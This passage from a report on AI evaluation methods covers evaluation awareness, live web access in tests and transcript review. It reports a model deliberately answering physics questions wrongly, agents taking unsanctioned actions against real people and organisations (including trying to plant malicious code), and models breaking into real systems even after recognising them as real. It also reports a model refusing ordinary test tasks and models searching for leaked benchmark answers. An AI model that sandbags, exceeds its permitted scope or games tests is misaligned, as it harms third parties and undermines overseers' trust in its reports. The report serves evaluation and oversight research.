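Both corrections link to an Anthropic post on evaluation awareness (when a model recognises that it is being tested) in BrowseComp. A model that works out which benchmark a question comes from can search for that benchmark's answers. The corrections don't separate these cases from those in which a model happened to find a leaked answer, so the 11 flagged answers can't be used to count how often a model recognised the test.

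A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a record in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose, because doing too well would count against it. More realistic inputs should make a test harder to recognise, but live web access also gives the model a way to check whether it is being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 included experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. This method doesn't depend on the model saying that it suspects one.

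### When a test affects other people

Live access can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

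In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI described the case in its report as the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

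AISI warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. The 19 actions were also connected, since most came from one sustained effort and some agents reused material that earlier ones had left online. The figure of 10 in 122 is therefore a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur. Later runs also started from different conditions than earlier ones, because the test had changed the internet it was using.

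In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. This can't fully explain their unsanctioned actions, because agents also took such actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which Anthropic started after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, which left the models with internet access although Anthropic had told them they had none.

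In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is partly fair, since the models had false information about their situation. But in all four runs of one incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, and that didn't make it stop. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

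### Balancing realism, repeatability and safety

Tests with live inputs are the most realistic but the hardest to repeat, because the web or the index changes between runs. Replaying saved pages partly solves this, but a new version of the system may request a page that nobody saved, so testing still requires some live runs.

The safety of a test depends more on what the system's outputs can affect than on how realistic its inputs are. A shadow system receives the same inputs as a finished product but can't act on them. An assistant that only reads live documents is also fairly safe to test, provided that its searches don't reveal private information. Agents whose task requires them to act on outside systems are harder to test safely. An operator can imitate those systems in a staging copy and block every other connection, but this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

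AISI's teams must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and its ranges will control in detail which connections an agent can make. AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. CAISI's list of approved sites is a similar compromise. Neither organisation has yet published measurements of how these controls affect scores, so the loss of realism is unknown.

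It usually makes sense to start with easy, repeatable tests and fix the obvious faults before using live inputs. But in the driving study, most of the disturbances that made the car fail had looked fairly mild on the recording. An operator who can run only a few live tests should therefore include some cases that seemed fine earlier, rather than letting the earlier results decide what to try.

### Reading the transcripts

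A transcript is the full record of a run, including the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and their results. Reading transcripts can show whether a test was realistic, whether two tests ran under the same conditions, and whether the model did anything dangerous.

A pass rate can be misleading. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks and found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by submitting variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" as its answer. The scoring counted these refusals as failures, which made them look like a lack of skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite other studies in which tool-use errors accounted for up to half or more of the failed tasks.

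Transcripts also reveal differences in test conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it offline. Scores reported under the same benchmark name therefore came from different input paths, and the benchmark's documentation had no clear rule on internet access.

People can't read every transcript, so evaluators use models to help. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models check each transcript against a list of known problems and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average rating was at least 5, and people confirmed every case it reported as successful cheating. The models were more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Starting with models that flagged too much also helped,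 because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases that were never flagged.

Random spot checks are a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. A reviewer that checked every transcript and wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal runs would have produced about 141 false alarms alongside the six real cases, which is still few enough for people to read.

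It is unclear how far to trust these reviewers. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists basic open questions, such as how much their accuracy falls on long transcripts and how much their verdicts vary when they read the same transcript twice. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a shared open-source tool, Inspect Scout, which should make such comparisons easier.

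Reviewing transcripts after a test can't prevent harm during it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and the company found them in July. AISI detected its incident about three days after the behaviour began, but through general security monitoring. AISI is now building monitors that watch an evaluation as it runs and can block an action before it takes effect.
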